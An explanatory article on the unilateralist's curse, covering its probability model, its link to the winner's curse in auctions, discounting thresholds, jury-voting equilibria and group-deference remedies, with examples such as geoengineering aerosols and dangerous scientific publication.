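# The unilateralist's curse and its remedies: how to stop one optimistic actor from triggering a risky action that affects everyone

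## Why the most optimistic of several actors ends up deciding

The unilateralist's curse is a problem in decision theory and game theory that arises when several people, organisations or states can each take, alone, an action that affects all of them. If each acts on its own honest estimate of whether the action is a good idea, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and harmful actions happen more often than any of them would want. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can lower the earth's temperature by releasing sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation decides separately. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and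 the average global temperature drops by almost one degree.

The nineteen refusals had no effect on the outcome, and ninety-nine would have had none either. Having more capable nations would only have made it more likely that one of them would act as the twentieth did. The number of capable actors could grow because the method is cheap. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, reckons that most cities could afford such a project, and that with so many possible starters it becomes almost certain that one of them will start.

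In a unilateralist situation, each member of a group can start or block an action, called the initiative, whatever the others think. To isolate the problem, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the initiative has the same value whoever carries it out, that this value is its contribution to the common good, and that every actor cares only about the common good. The actors disagree only about how large that contribution would be.

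### A model with honest errors

Let V* be the initiative's true value, meaning its net contribution to the common good. None of the N actors knows V*. Each actor's estimate equals V* plus an error. The errors are independent and share one distribution, F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. Every actor follows the naive rule of acting if and only if its own estimate is above zero.

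Suppose the initiative is harmful, so that V* is negative. An actor goes wrong when its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means an error larger than −V*. The probability of that is

p = 1 − F(−V*).

All N actors hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one of them acts is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

For a worked case, take errors from the standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one) and set V* at −1, so that the harm equals one standard deviation of the error. Then F(1) is 0.841 and p is 0.159. A single actor with sole charge of the decision would make the mistake about 16% of the time. With four actors the figure is 49.9%, and with five it is 58%. (Bostrom and colleagues have the probability passing 50% at four actors. It falls a hair short, and the fifth takes it over. Nothing in the argument hangs on this.)

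| Number of actors | Chance that at least one launches an initiative with V* = −1 | Average error of the highest estimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 29.2% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 82.2% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 96.8% | 1.87 |

The last column shows the average value of the highest estimate, using figures from a standard statistical table, *Expected values of normal order statistics*. Although each actor's estimate is right on average, and so is the group's average estimate, the highest estimate is too high on average, and the error grows with the size of the group. With twenty nations and a true value of −1, the highest estimate averages +0.87. The project will therefore often look clearly worthwhile, not borderline, to the nation that sprays. Condorcet's jury theorem, under which larger groups judge better, doesn't apply here because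 it concerns majority decisions, and a nation can spray without majority support.

Having more actors helps when an initiative is good. If V* is +1, a single actor would wrongly pass it up 16% of the time, but five actors miss it only if all five are too pessimistic, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. This gain doesn't make up for the extra harm from bad initiatives. If initiatives worth +1 and −1 are equally common, the average value per initiative is 0.34 with a lone decision-maker, 0.21 with five actors who are each free to go ahead, and 0.02 with twenty. Going from one actor to twenty therefore removes nearly all the value of having anyone decide, even though the added actors are well-meaning and equally competent.

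In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working-paper version of the article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove in an endnote that the chance of a wrong launch rises towards certainty as N grows. This chance is P = 1 − F(−V*)^N, and when F(−V*) is below one, F(−V*)^N shrinks towards zero as N grows. The exception is when errors have an upper limit and the initiative is so bad that even the largest possible error could not make it look good. Normal errors have no such limit, but it still takes very many actors to make the launch of a very bad initiative likely. Twenty actors launch it 37% of the time at V* = −2, but less than 3% of the time at V* = −3. The curse is therefore mainly a problem for initiatives that are moderately bad compared with the uncertainty about them.

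The size of the harm relative to the spread of errors matters more than its absolute size. If the errors are twice as spread out and V* stays at −1, a single actor's chance of a mistake rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance for five actors rises from 58% to 84%. Armstrong gives a reason to expect wide spreads where they do the most harm. Rare disasters leave little data, so estimates of them depend heavily on models, and people with different models reach very different views. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Extra actors add less to the risk when they share an error, for example because they have all read the same flawed study.

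This can happen even when no actor is reckless or selfish. The blog post *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of an organisation that alone turns the moral status of AI systems into a political issue and so harms the cause. The organisation sincerely pursues the same goals as everyone else and is no more prone to error. Because it damages its own goals, the situation is a curse for the actor who goes ahead as well as for those who hold back.

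### The winner's curse

Economists knew this selection effect from auctions long before anyone applied it to altruists. In a common-value auction, the object is worth the same to every bidder, but no bidder knows how much. Drilling rights are the standard example, since the amount of oil under a tract doesn't depend on who drills it. The company whose experts guess highest tends to bid highest, so companies tend to win the tracts they have overvalued. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes two ways the winner can then be "cursed". It may pay more than the tract is worth and lose money, or it may make a smaller profit than it expected.

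The idea came from bidding for oil leases. In the early 1960s the oil company Atlantic Refining won virtually everything it bid on at a lease sale in the Gulf of Mexico, which strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, who worked in the company's research department, told AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, that everyone agreed the bids had to come down, but each department lowered them without knowing what the others were doing. The geologists reduced the estimated odds of striking oil, the geophysicists reduced the size of the targets, and Bill Campbell in research took off another 30% or so. At the next sale the company bought nothing. Campbell and a colleague, Bob Clapp, then built a proper simulation of the bidding, and in 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell published the paper that introduced the term "winner's curse".

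Auctions of coin jars show that a group can be too pessimistic on average and still leave the decision to someone who is too optimistic. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions among MBA students at Boston University, selling jars of coins and paper clips that were each worth $8, which the students did not know. Thaler reports that the students' average guess was $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01, an average loss of about $2. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about altruists. A general leaning towards caution may offset the curse in a small group, but as long as large errors remain possible, a large enough group will include someone who makes one. The auctions are only a demonstration, because the students had no practice and got no feedback between rounds, and a few very high bids accounted for much of the loss.

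Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, survey experiments that met these objections. Each bidder receives a private signal within a known distance ε of the true value, with every point in that range equally likely. The highest of n signals overshoots the true value by an average of (n − 1)/(n + 1) times ε, or 60% of ε for four bidders and 75% for seven. The unilateralist model has normal rather than uniform errors, but there too the average overshoot grows with the number of actors. Bidders with some experience made an average profit of $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four. In groups of six or seven, the same people lost an average of $0.54 per auction, when correct play would have earned them $4.82. They had learned to cope with the milder problem in small groups but did not adjust when more rivals made it worse.

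It is much less clear whether oil companies keep falling into the trap. Thaler cites one study of 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969, which found that 62% of the tracts were dry and the average lease lost $192,128 in present value. Another analysis of the same sales, using different assumptions, found that the firms made money, though 12 of the 18 main bidders would have done better with lower bids. Kagel and Levin warn that such data nearly always allow another explanation, such as firms misjudging how many rivals would turn up. More recent evidence points the other way. Martin, Pesendorfer and Shannon (2025), in *Underbidding for Oil and Gas Tracts*, cite later work that found rational bidding in offshore sales, and in their own data from New Mexico the bids were far too low. A bidder there could have doubled its expected payoff by tripling its bids. Martin and colleagues suspect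 collusion but don't claim to have proved it.

Economists use the term "winner's curse" for both the overshoot of the highest estimate and the loss that follows from it. The overshoot is a matter of arithmetic, but the loss depends on what bidders do, because a bidder who understands the overshoot can bid less. The same is true of the unilateralist's curse. The naive rule is an assumption about how people behave, and actors who require a higher estimate before they act can avoid some of the harm.

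### What changes when the actors are altruists

Each bidder in an auction wants the tract if it is good for that bidder, whereas each actor in a unilateralist situation wants the initiative to happen if it is good for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues treat this difference in goals and the nature of the decision as all that separates the winner's curse from the unilateralist's curse, but the difference in goals has many consequences.

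An oil company that overpays at auction hurts itself, and the seller keeps the extra money, whereas a nation that wrongly sprays aerosols hurts the nineteen that judged correctly and everyone who had no say. Repeated losses can also drive a careless bidder out of the auction, but the model includes nothing that would remove a careless altruist.

A company that overvalues a good tract by half may well lose money on it, because its bid depends on its estimate. Among altruists, however, an overestimate matters only when it makes a harmful initiative look beneficial. If a nation overrates a good project by half and goes ahead, it still does what it should have done anyway.

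Altruists also face simpler incentives than bidders do. Thaler points out that extra rivals give a bidder a reason to bid higher, because winning takes a higher bid, and a reason to bid lower, because a winner who beats more rivals is more likely to have overestimated the value. Only the reason for caution applies to an altruist. If an initiative is good and another nation launches it, the nation that held back has lost nothing. Caution should therefore come more easily to altruists than to oil companies, provided they recognize their situation.

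### When any one actor can block

The reverse happens when an initiative needs everyone's cooperation. Any single actor can then stop it, so the most pessimistic actor decides. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Norse mythology, in which the goddess of the underworld promised to release the god Baldr if every object in the world, alive or dead, would weep for him. Everything wept except one giantess, so Baldr was not released. Treaties that every signatory must ratify and committees that cannot meet unless all their members attend have the same structure.

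The same mathematics applies to vetoes, with the sign reversed. If a project has a true value of +1 and each of five actors holds a veto, the chance that at least one of them wrongly thinks it harmful is 58%. With twenty actors, it is 97%. Giving all twenty nations a veto over the aerosols would therefore block almost every bad scheme, but also almost every good one.

The best-known real example of one actor blocking a group is the veto in the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. The example is unclear because it is hard to tell from outside whether a government is sincerely pessimistic or has a stake in the result. Many vetoes plainly serve national interests. Others may rest on an honest disagreement about the common good, or at least their defenders describe them that way. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution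 on Israeli settlements by arguing that the text would hinder peace talks.

The blocking case differs from the original in what happens afterwards, which the basic model leaves out. A refusal usually leaves the question open, so a blocked resolution can come back next year, but an irreversible launch settles it permanently. Irreversibility therefore makes the curse worse. Suppose five actors reconsider an irreversible initiative once a year, with independent errors each time. After four years they have had twenty chances to go wrong, and the probability that someone has launched it is 97%, as in the twenty-nation case. Real errors persist from one year to the next, so the true figure would be lower, but preventing a launch would still require every actor to hold back every time.

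The problem is milder but remains if others can undo the initiative. Bostrom and colleagues note that reversing mistakes takes resources, and that harm may occur before anyone notices it. Actors who disagree may also waste resources by repeatedly undoing each other's work.

### A race is a different problem

A race can also end in a dangerous act that most people would have preferred to avoid, and discussions of risky technology often confuse races with the unilateralist's curse. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has an incentive to finish first, and will skimp on safety precautions if that helps. The paper then works out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The outcome can be dangerous even if no team misjudges anything. *Are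 we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) describes the same problem for two states. Both would rather pause together than race, but each fears that if it pauses alone, the other will race on to a risky victory.

The unilateralist's curse differs from a race in how the actors would respond if everybody learned the true value of the initiative. The curse would end, because the actors all want the same thing and the only problem was one actor's mistake about the facts. A race would continue unless the danger turned out to be so great that self-interest alone gave the actors reason to stop. Self-interest drives a race because each actor cares a great deal about who gets there first. The unilateralist model assumes that this makes no difference to them, so honest error is enough to cause the curse.

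The unilateralist's curse and the race model call for different remedies. Bostrom and colleagues call shared data and reasoning a first line of defence against the curse. But Armstrong and colleagues found that information can do harm in the race model, where the danger increases as teams learn more about each other. Racers also need some assurance that their rivals will keep an agreement that each has a reason to break. Altruists who accept a common rule have much less reason to break it, although one who remains convinced that the group is wrong may still be tempted.

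Real cases, such as the aerosols, can involve both problems. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls geoengineering a "free-driver" problem because it is so cheap that one state that believes itself in peril could do it alone. If that state has overestimated the benefits to the world, better information could stop it. But it might spray to save its own harvest, knowing that its neighbours will suffer, and then better information would not help because its estimate was already correct.

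## Discounting one's own estimate

The curse depends on the naive rule, under which each actor goes ahead whenever its own estimate of an initiative's value is above zero. The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that informal discussions of the curse tend to leave out how irrational that rule is. On this view, well-meaning actors need no special norm to protect them from one another. Each only has to estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that nobody else would act. Everyone else's reluctance is evidence against the initiative, so this lowers the actor's estimate, and one that was just above zero falls below it. An actor can make this correction without talking to the others or even knowing who they are.

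### From bidders to altruists

Auction theorists worked out the correction first. Robert Wilson, who shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics, gave the first rigorous account of how a careful bidder should behave when the object is worth the same to everyone. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), in *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats*, explains it with two oil companies bidding for a lease. Each has a survey whose result equals the true value plus an error that averages zero. Taken alone, a company's survey result x₁ is its best estimate. But the company with the higher result wins, so a company that wins learns that its rival's result x₂ was lower. Its best estimate should then fall:

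E[V* | x₁, x₂ < x₁] < x₁.

The left-hand side is the expected value of the lease given the company's own survey and the fact that it has won. A company can calculate this lower figure before the auction and should base its bid on it. Economists call this bid shading. The company should reduce its bid more when it has more rivals, because the highest estimate then tends to overshoot by more.

An altruist never pays a price, but the same reasoning applies. Take one of the twenty nations that could spray aerosols. If some other nation is going to spray, the aerosols will go up whatever this one does, and its choice makes no difference. If no other nation is going to, its choice settles the outcome: spraying produces V* and holding back produces zero. The expected gain from deciding to spray is therefore

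Pr(nobody else acts) × E[V* | own estimate, nobody else acts].

The first factor is a probability and can't be negative, so whether spraying is a good idea depends only on the second. An actor is decisive when nobody else would act. A rational altruist doesn't know whether it is decisive, but it judges the initiative as though it were, because its decision has no consequences otherwise.

Bostrom and colleagues describe the correction in two ways. The actor supposes either that its own estimate is the highest or that everybody else thinks the initiative should not go ahead. These suppositions differ slightly for a very optimistic actor, since the others could all have lower estimates and some of them could still be willing to act. They coincide for an actor whose estimate is only just high enough to act on, and that actor's case determines how high the threshold for acting should be.

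### How high to set the bar

To calculate the threshold its estimate must exceed before it acts, an actor needs a prior, which is its view of how valuable initiatives of this kind tend to be before it looks at the evidence on this one. Bostrom and colleagues use a standard normal prior, so good and bad initiatives are equally common and most are worth between −1 and +1. Each actor's estimate is the initiative's true value plus an independent standard normal error. Each actor acts if and only if its own estimate exceeds a threshold T, which is the same for all actors.

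Moving T slightly changes the outcome only when one actor's estimate lies right at T and all the others lie below it. If the initiative is worth more than zero on average in that situation, T is too high, and if it is worth less, T is too low. The best threshold therefore satisfies

E[V* | own estimate = T, all other estimates below T] = 0.

A lone actor should act on any estimate above zero. Bostrom and colleagues find that the best threshold rises to 0.54 for two actors and about 1 for four. Solving the equation gives the same figures. Each pair of percentages or values in the table lists the naive rule first and the best threshold second.

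| Actors | Best threshold | Chance of launching when V* = −1 | Chance of no launch when V* = +1 | Average value per initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% → 12% | 3% → 10% | 0.28 → 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 50% → 9% | 0.1% → 6% | 0.23 → 0.33 |

An actor who knew V* exactly would average 0.40. Four naive actors do worse than one, but four who use the threshold do better than one and make fewer mistakes of both kinds. They miss 6% of initiatives worth +1, which naive actors would almost never miss, but this loss is small compared with the benefit of cutting harmful launches from a half to a tenth.

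The thresholds are close to the average overshoot of the highest estimate, which is 0.56 for two actors and 1.03 for four. If the actors know almost nothing in advance about the initiative's value, the best threshold equals the average overshoot, because an actor whose estimate is the highest should expect it to be too high by that much. In the blocking case the signs reverse, and each of four veto-holders should veto only an initiative it rates below about −1.

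The threshold also keeps working in very large groups, at least when errors are normally distributed. The highest of a thousand such errors is large but quite predictable, more so than the highest of four. A group that sets its threshold at the expected highest error will act on most good initiatives and few bad ones.

### What an actor has to know

Bostrom and colleagues point out that their calculation assumes every actor knows the prior and the distribution of the errors, and knows that the errors are independent and that the others are using the same strategy. Usually an actor must also know or estimate how many others could act. Some of these requirements are much harder to meet than others.

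Actors can misjudge how many of them there are and still get most of the benefit of discounting. Suppose there are four, but each thinks there are only two and so uses a threshold of 0.54. Their average value per initiative is 0.30, compared with 0.23 under the naive rule and 0.33 with the correct threshold, so they still get about three quarters of the benefit. Actors who are too cautious and use a threshold of 1.5 also average about 0.30.

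The width of the prior also has little effect on the threshold. If the prior is centred on zero, two actors should set their threshold between 0.51 and 0.56 however wide it is. The prior's mean matters a lot, because if initiatives of this kind are worth −1 on average, with the same spreads as before, even an actor who decides alone should require an estimate above +1. That is ordinary caution about a bad class of projects, and the discount for other people's silence is added to it.

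An actor also has to judge how large its own errors are, because doubling them roughly doubles the threshold. Their size is harder to know than the number of capable nations, and people who are overconfident about their estimates will underestimate their errors and set the threshold too low.

Shared errors reduce how much a nation should discount its own estimate. Four nations that rely on the same climate model have less independent evidence, so the fourth learns less from the other three's refusal to act. If half the variance of the errors is common to all four and the prior is very wide, the threshold for acting falls from 1.03 to 0.73. It falls because discounting can correct only the part of an error that the others don't share, so a lower threshold doesn't mean the nations are safer.

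An actor's threshold should depend most on how the others decide, and it should be higher when they are less cautious. If one of two actors follows the naive rule, the other should raise its threshold from 0.54 to 0.84. A naive actor holds back only when its estimate is below zero, so its refusal is stronger evidence against the initiative than that of a cautious actor, who might have rated the initiative at +0.5 and still declined.

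### When the evidence is only a yes or a no

The argument comes from work on juries and is easiest to check in a model where each actor gets a single favourable or unfavourable signal. When a conviction has to be unanimous, any juror can prevent it, so a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that jurors who take this into account may vote to convict even when their own evidence points to innocence, and that a unanimity rule can then lead to many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* reverses the setting by considering a group of scientists, any of whom can publish a dangerous discovery, so that it stays secret only if all of them keep quiet.

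Let there be n scientists. Publication is good or bad with equal prior probability, and each scientist independently receives a signal that is correct with probability p, which is above one half. Suppose they all follow the naive rule and publish if and only if their signal is favourable. A scientist with a favourable signal who is decisive can infer that the other n − 1 signals were all unfavourable. By Bayes' rule, the probability that publication is good is then

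p(1 − p)^(n−1) / [p(1 − p)^(n−1) + (1 − p)p^(n−1)] = 1 / [1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n−2)].

If n scientists each follow the naive rule of publishing when their own signal is favourable, one scientist's decision to publish changes the outcome only when all the others have unfavourable signals. In that case, assuming independent signals and even prior odds, the probability that publishing is good is below one half whenever n is at least three. With signals that are 75% accurate, it is 25% for three scientists and less than one in a million for fifteen. A scientist who wants the best outcome should therefore keep quiet despite a favourable signal. The naive rule is not an equilibrium, because each scientist would do better to abandon it while the others follow it.

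Never publishing is not an equilibrium either. If all the scientists keep quiet whatever their signals, the silence of the others carries no information. A scientist with a favourable signal then has only that signal to go on, puts the chance that publication is good at 75%, and should publish. Each scientist's reasoning therefore seems circular, because the others' silence is strong evidence against publishing only if they would have published on a favourable signal.

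The way out is for scientists with a favourable signal to publish some of the time. Let r be the probability that they do, while scientists with an unfavourable signal always keep quiet. The post also allows the two kinds of mistake to differ in cost. Let q be the probability of a good result above which a scientist would want publication, so that q is one half when the mistakes are equally bad. If publication is good, any other scientist keeps quiet with probability 1 − pr, and if it is bad, with probability 1 − (1 − p)r. A scientist is willing to randomise only if publishing and keeping quiet look equally good, which means that the probability in the decisive case must equal q:

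p(1 − pr)^(n−1) / [p(1 − pr)^(n−1) + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)r)^(n−1)] = q.

Solving for r gives

r = (A − 1) / [pA − (1 − p)], where A = [p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q)]^(1/(n−1)).

If the formula gives more than one, scientists with a favourable signal always publish. This happens in small groups that regard a missed opportunity as the worse mistake. Take three scientists, signals that are 60% accurate and a threshold of 30%. If the others follow the naive rule, a decisive scientist puts the chance that publication is good at 40% after a favourable signal and 23% after an unfavourable one. The first is above the threshold and the second below it, so the naive rule is an equilibrium after all. (The post's own example sets the threshold at 10%, which is so low that even a scientist with an unfavourable signal would want to publish.)

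For fifteen scientists with 75% accurate signals and a threshold of one half, A is 1.082 and r is 14.5%, so each scientist who thinks publication would be good goes ahead about one time in seven. If publication is bad, the chance that somebody publishes is 1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.145)^15, or 43%, compared with 99% under the naive rule. If publication is good, the chance that nobody publishes is (1 − 0.75 × 0.145)^15, or 18%.

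As the group grows, r shrinks towards zero, but the two error rates do not. They approach

1 − [q(1 − p) / ((1 − q)p)]^((1−p)/(2p−1)) and [q(1 − p) / ((1 − q)p)]^(p/(2p−1)).

With p at 75% and q at one half, the expression in square brackets is one third and the exponents are 0.5 and 1.5, so the limits are 42% and 19%. We can check these limits using the expected number of scientists who publish. In a very large group, n times r settles at about 2.2, so the expected number is a quarter of that, or 0.55, when publication is bad, and three quarters, or 1.65, when it is good. When many people each have a small chance of acting, the probability that none of them does is e^(−0.55), or 58%, in the bad case and e^(−1.65), or 19%, in the good case. The 42% limit is the remaining probability in the bad case, that at least one scientist publishes.

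The error rates in a large group depend on how bad a harmful publication is compared with a missed good one. If the scientists want publication only when it is at least 70% likely to be good, the chance of a harmful publication falls to 12%, but they fail to publish 69% of the good discoveries.

These results only partly support the view that rational actors need no norm. Rationality prevents the near-certain disaster that the naive model predicts, but fifteen rational scientists still make the wrong decision 30% of the time on average, compared with 25% for a single scientist with sole charge. They also publish 62% of the discoveries when only half are worth publishing. The post concludes that even Bostrom and colleagues may have been too optimistic in saying that rational actors lift the curse, and it notes that a majority vote would do far better.

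Extra actors help in the normal model but hurt in this one because here a scientist's evidence is only a yes or a no. The scientist can't wait for stronger evidence, and can be more careful only by ignoring a favourable signal most of the time, at random, which throws information away. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, replaced the two signals with a continuous range and found that the randomising typically disappears. Jurors then use a fixed cut-off, and only one whose evidence falls exactly on it is indifferent between the two votes. Under unanimity, errors still persist in large juries if no single piece of evidence can be overwhelming. Duggan and Martinelli (1999), in a later version of the paper, showed that the errors may vanish if it can be. Normal errors fall under this second case, because a high enough estimate can be arbitrarily convincing.

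Real evidence lies somewhere between the two models. A government considering aerosols has a graded estimate and can require a large margin before acting. But in a very large group, the normal model allows one government's evidence to outweigh the contrary judgement of roughly a hundred equally competent governments, and no climate study is conclusive enough to justify that.

### Would anyone break a good rule?

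A rule that everyone should follow is of little use if each actor does better by breaking it. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves that altruists don't face this problem when they have the same goals and the same chance of seeing any given piece of evidence, and can't communicate. A strategy sets how likely an actor is to act after each observation it might make. If all the actors use the best strategy they could share, or even one that no small change to the shared strategy would improve, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single actor can improve the outcome by doing something else.

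To prove this, suppose one actor could improve the outcome by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs. Since the actors are identical, the change would help equally whichever of them made it. Now let all n actors make a small part of the change together. When the part is small enough, the effects of the separate changes add up, because two actors will almost never both behave differently as a result. The shared strategy would then have improved, but it was already the best one, so no such change can exist.

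*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proved a more general version for any game in which all the players receive the same payoff. The result also holds approximately if the players' goals differ slightly or the strategy is slightly short of optimal. This helps the case for discounting, because altruists who have agreed on a threshold don't need anyone to enforce it. A nation that understands the rule has no reason of its own to spray when its estimate is below the threshold.

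A rule can be an equilibrium and still be a bad rule, though. If all the scientists publish regardless of their signals, no one scientist's choice changes the outcome, so nobody can improve matters by keeping quiet, and that is an equilibrium too. Armstrong showed that the best shared rule is among the equilibria. This guarantee also depends on a well-defined prior. In *Unanimity under Ambiguity*, Fabrizi, Lippert and colleagues (2024) studied juries that have no single prior probability of guilt, and found that this can drastically undermine an earlier result about the quality of equilibrium decisions. Actors facing an unprecedented technology may well lack a single prior too.

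The equilibrium is weaker when the best shared strategy involves randomising. Armstrong showed that a single actor can then change all of its random choices as it likes without affecting the expected outcome. Suppose one of the fifteen scientists stops randomising and publishes on every favourable signal. The chance of a harmful publication rises from 43% to 55%, but the chance of missing a good one falls from 18% to 5%. The average error rate stays at 30%, so the scientist has no reason to return to the rule.

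If a second scientist does the same, the average error rate rises to 33%, and if all fifteen do, it reaches 49%. Each scientist could reason that their own lapse would be harmless if the others kept to the rule. Because the rule is only a weak equilibrium, people have no incentive to abandon it, but also none to return to it once they drift.

The result changes if the other fourteen know that one colleague publishes on every favourable signal, because that colleague's silence then becomes strong evidence against publishing. In the decisive case, the chance that publication is good drops from 50% to 27%, so all fourteen should keep quiet. If they do, one person decides for the group with an error rate of 25%, which is lower than under the best rule they could all have shared. Armstrong anticipated something like this, remarking that actors with different roles could plausibly do better than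 actors with identical ones. But identical actors who can't communicate have no way of choosing who gets which role.

Emmons and colleagues give a simpler example with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. If the taxis can't coordinate, each should toss a coin. But if one taxi favours the homeward trip even slightly, the other should always take the workers. They proved that, except in degenerate cases, the best shared strategy is unstable in this way whenever it involves randomising. When they randomly generated payoffs for games with two to five players, they found such instability in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size of the game. A threshold on a graded estimate avoids the problem because it doesn't require actors to randomise. An actor who departs from it makes the expected outcome worse.

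### Can people do the calculation?

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the full Bayesian method may usually be infeasible in practice. Even unbiased people have limited powers of calculation, and they seldom have a single number for an initiative's value that they could adjust by half a standard deviation.

Auction experiments suggest that people have difficulty with one particular step, which is working out what it would mean if the other side accepted their offer. In experiments that Holt and Sherman published in 1994, buyers made offers to sellers. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares the average bids with those of a fully rational buyer and those of a buyer who ignores what the seller's behaviour reveals. In a design where ignoring it should lead to overbidding, people bid 3.78 on average, when the rational bid was about 3. In a design where it should lead to underbidding, they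 bid 0.74, when the rational bid was about 1. Where it should make no difference, they bid 2.03, almost exactly the rational 2, so they could handle the rest of the problem.

Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe how people don't recognise that two weak signals of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. This is a further difficulty because an actor who conditions on being decisive has to combine many weak signals. In the example of the fifteen scientists, one colleague's silence lowers the odds that publication is good by less than 8%, which seems negligible. Fourteen silences together divide the odds by three, enough to cancel out the scientist's own favourable signal.

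Experience can teach bidders to bid below their own estimates, because they find out when they have overpaid and can adjust in later auctions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that equilibrium theory is mainly about players who have had a chance to learn or to coordinate their expectations. It is hard to see how a government would get similar practice at deciding whether to release aerosols. Still, *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* found that many subjects did vote against their own evidence under a unanimity rule, much as the theory predicts.

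Actors can benefit without getting the calculation right, which is the best reply to the objection. Four actors who all set their threshold at half the correct level, or at one and a half times that level, still get most of the benefit. They don't each have to do the mathematics either, because somebody can work out the thresholds once and publish them as a rule of thumb, such as "with four possible actors, don't go ahead unless the estimate is a full standard error above zero". An actor who can't put a number on the initiative can still ask whether the case for it would hold up if every other competent person had looked at it and declined. This question serves much the same purpose as a threshold, and a project that looks only marginally worthwhile will usually fail it.

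Another weakness of a rule of thumb that individuals apply in private is that it restrains only those who use it, however good their arithmetic. If three of four actors apply the threshold of 1 and the fourth doesn't know about it, the chance that somebody launches an initiative worth −1 is 21%, compared with 50% if none of them discounted and 9% if all four did. Most of the remaining risk comes from the fourth actor, and the other three can't remove that part by being more careful.

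## Deferring to the group

Discounting leaves each actor free to go ahead once its own estimate is high enough. Bostrom and colleagues treat discounting as one way to follow a more general rule, the principle of conformity. Under this principle, anyone in a unilateralist situation who is acting for the common good should reduce their "likelihood of unilaterally undertaking or spoiling the initiative" to the level expected in advance to lift the curse.

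A policy "lifts the curse" if we should expect it to remove any excess or shortage of initiatives that the curse would otherwise cause, if everyone in such situations followed it. Never acting doesn't lift the curse, because it produces a shortage. A policy that lifts the curse can still get many individual cases wrong, since the definition concerns only the group's bias towards action or inaction. The definition also doesn't cover what one actor achieves by following the policy alone.

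*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* notes that the principle doesn't specify how to comply with it. Besides discounting, actors can try to settle their disagreement or let the group decide despite it.

### Sharing the evidence

The same post gives an example of ten organisations, each of which is right 90% of the time about whether a campaign would help their common cause. If a campaign would do harm and each organisation follows its own judgement, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If looking for flaws in its own reasoning cuts each organisation's error rate to 7%, that chance rises to 48%. If criticism from outsiders then cuts the error rate to 3%, it rises to 74%. These error rates are invented, so the example illustrates only how much small improvements matter when any of ten actors can go wrong.

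An organisation can also ask the others. Suppose the campaign was initially as likely to do good as harm, and nine equally reliable organisations have independently concluded that it would do harm. The odds against it are then 9^8 (about 43 million) to one, and the lone optimist should drop the plan. But if all nine took their view from the same report, they count as one opinion against the optimist's, and the odds are even. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a blog post critical of the idea, raises this worry about majorities that rely on a single source.

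In principle, people can reach agreement without exchanging their evidence. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if rational people start from the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the probabilities, knows that the others know them, and so on without end.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann puts the chance that a project is good at a, and Bob puts it at b. Let C stand for everything that is common knowledge between them. Ann's private information could be any of several things compatible with C, and each must lead her to a, because otherwise a would not be common knowledge. Her probability given C alone is an average over these possibilities, so it is also a. By the same reasoning, Bob's probability given C alone is b. Since they share a prior, these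 two probabilities are the same, so a must equal b.

For example, suppose that of five scientists with 75% accurate signals about whether to publish, one has a favourable signal and announces a probability of 75%, while the other four announce 25%. Everyone can work out that one signal was favourable and four were unfavourable, so all five arrive at 3.6%. The curse disappears because nobody is now more optimistic than the rest.

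However, people can agree without having used their evidence well. Suppose a machine works if and only if its two parts are the same type, and there are two equally common types. One engineer has seen the first part and another has seen the second. Both put the chance that the machine works at 50%, so they agree and learn nothing from exchanging probabilities. If they described the parts they had seen, they would know whether it works.

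The theorem's main weakness as a remedy is that it assumes a shared prior. Suppose one nation initially gives aerosols a 90% chance of being beneficial and another gives them 10%. They then study the same evidence and agree that it is three times as likely if the aerosols are beneficial as if they are not. The first nation moves to 96% and the second to 25%, so they still disagree about whether to spray. Bostrom and colleagues add that making everyone's honest probability common knowledge is hard, as sharing data is, because communication takes effort and the actors may not know who the others are.

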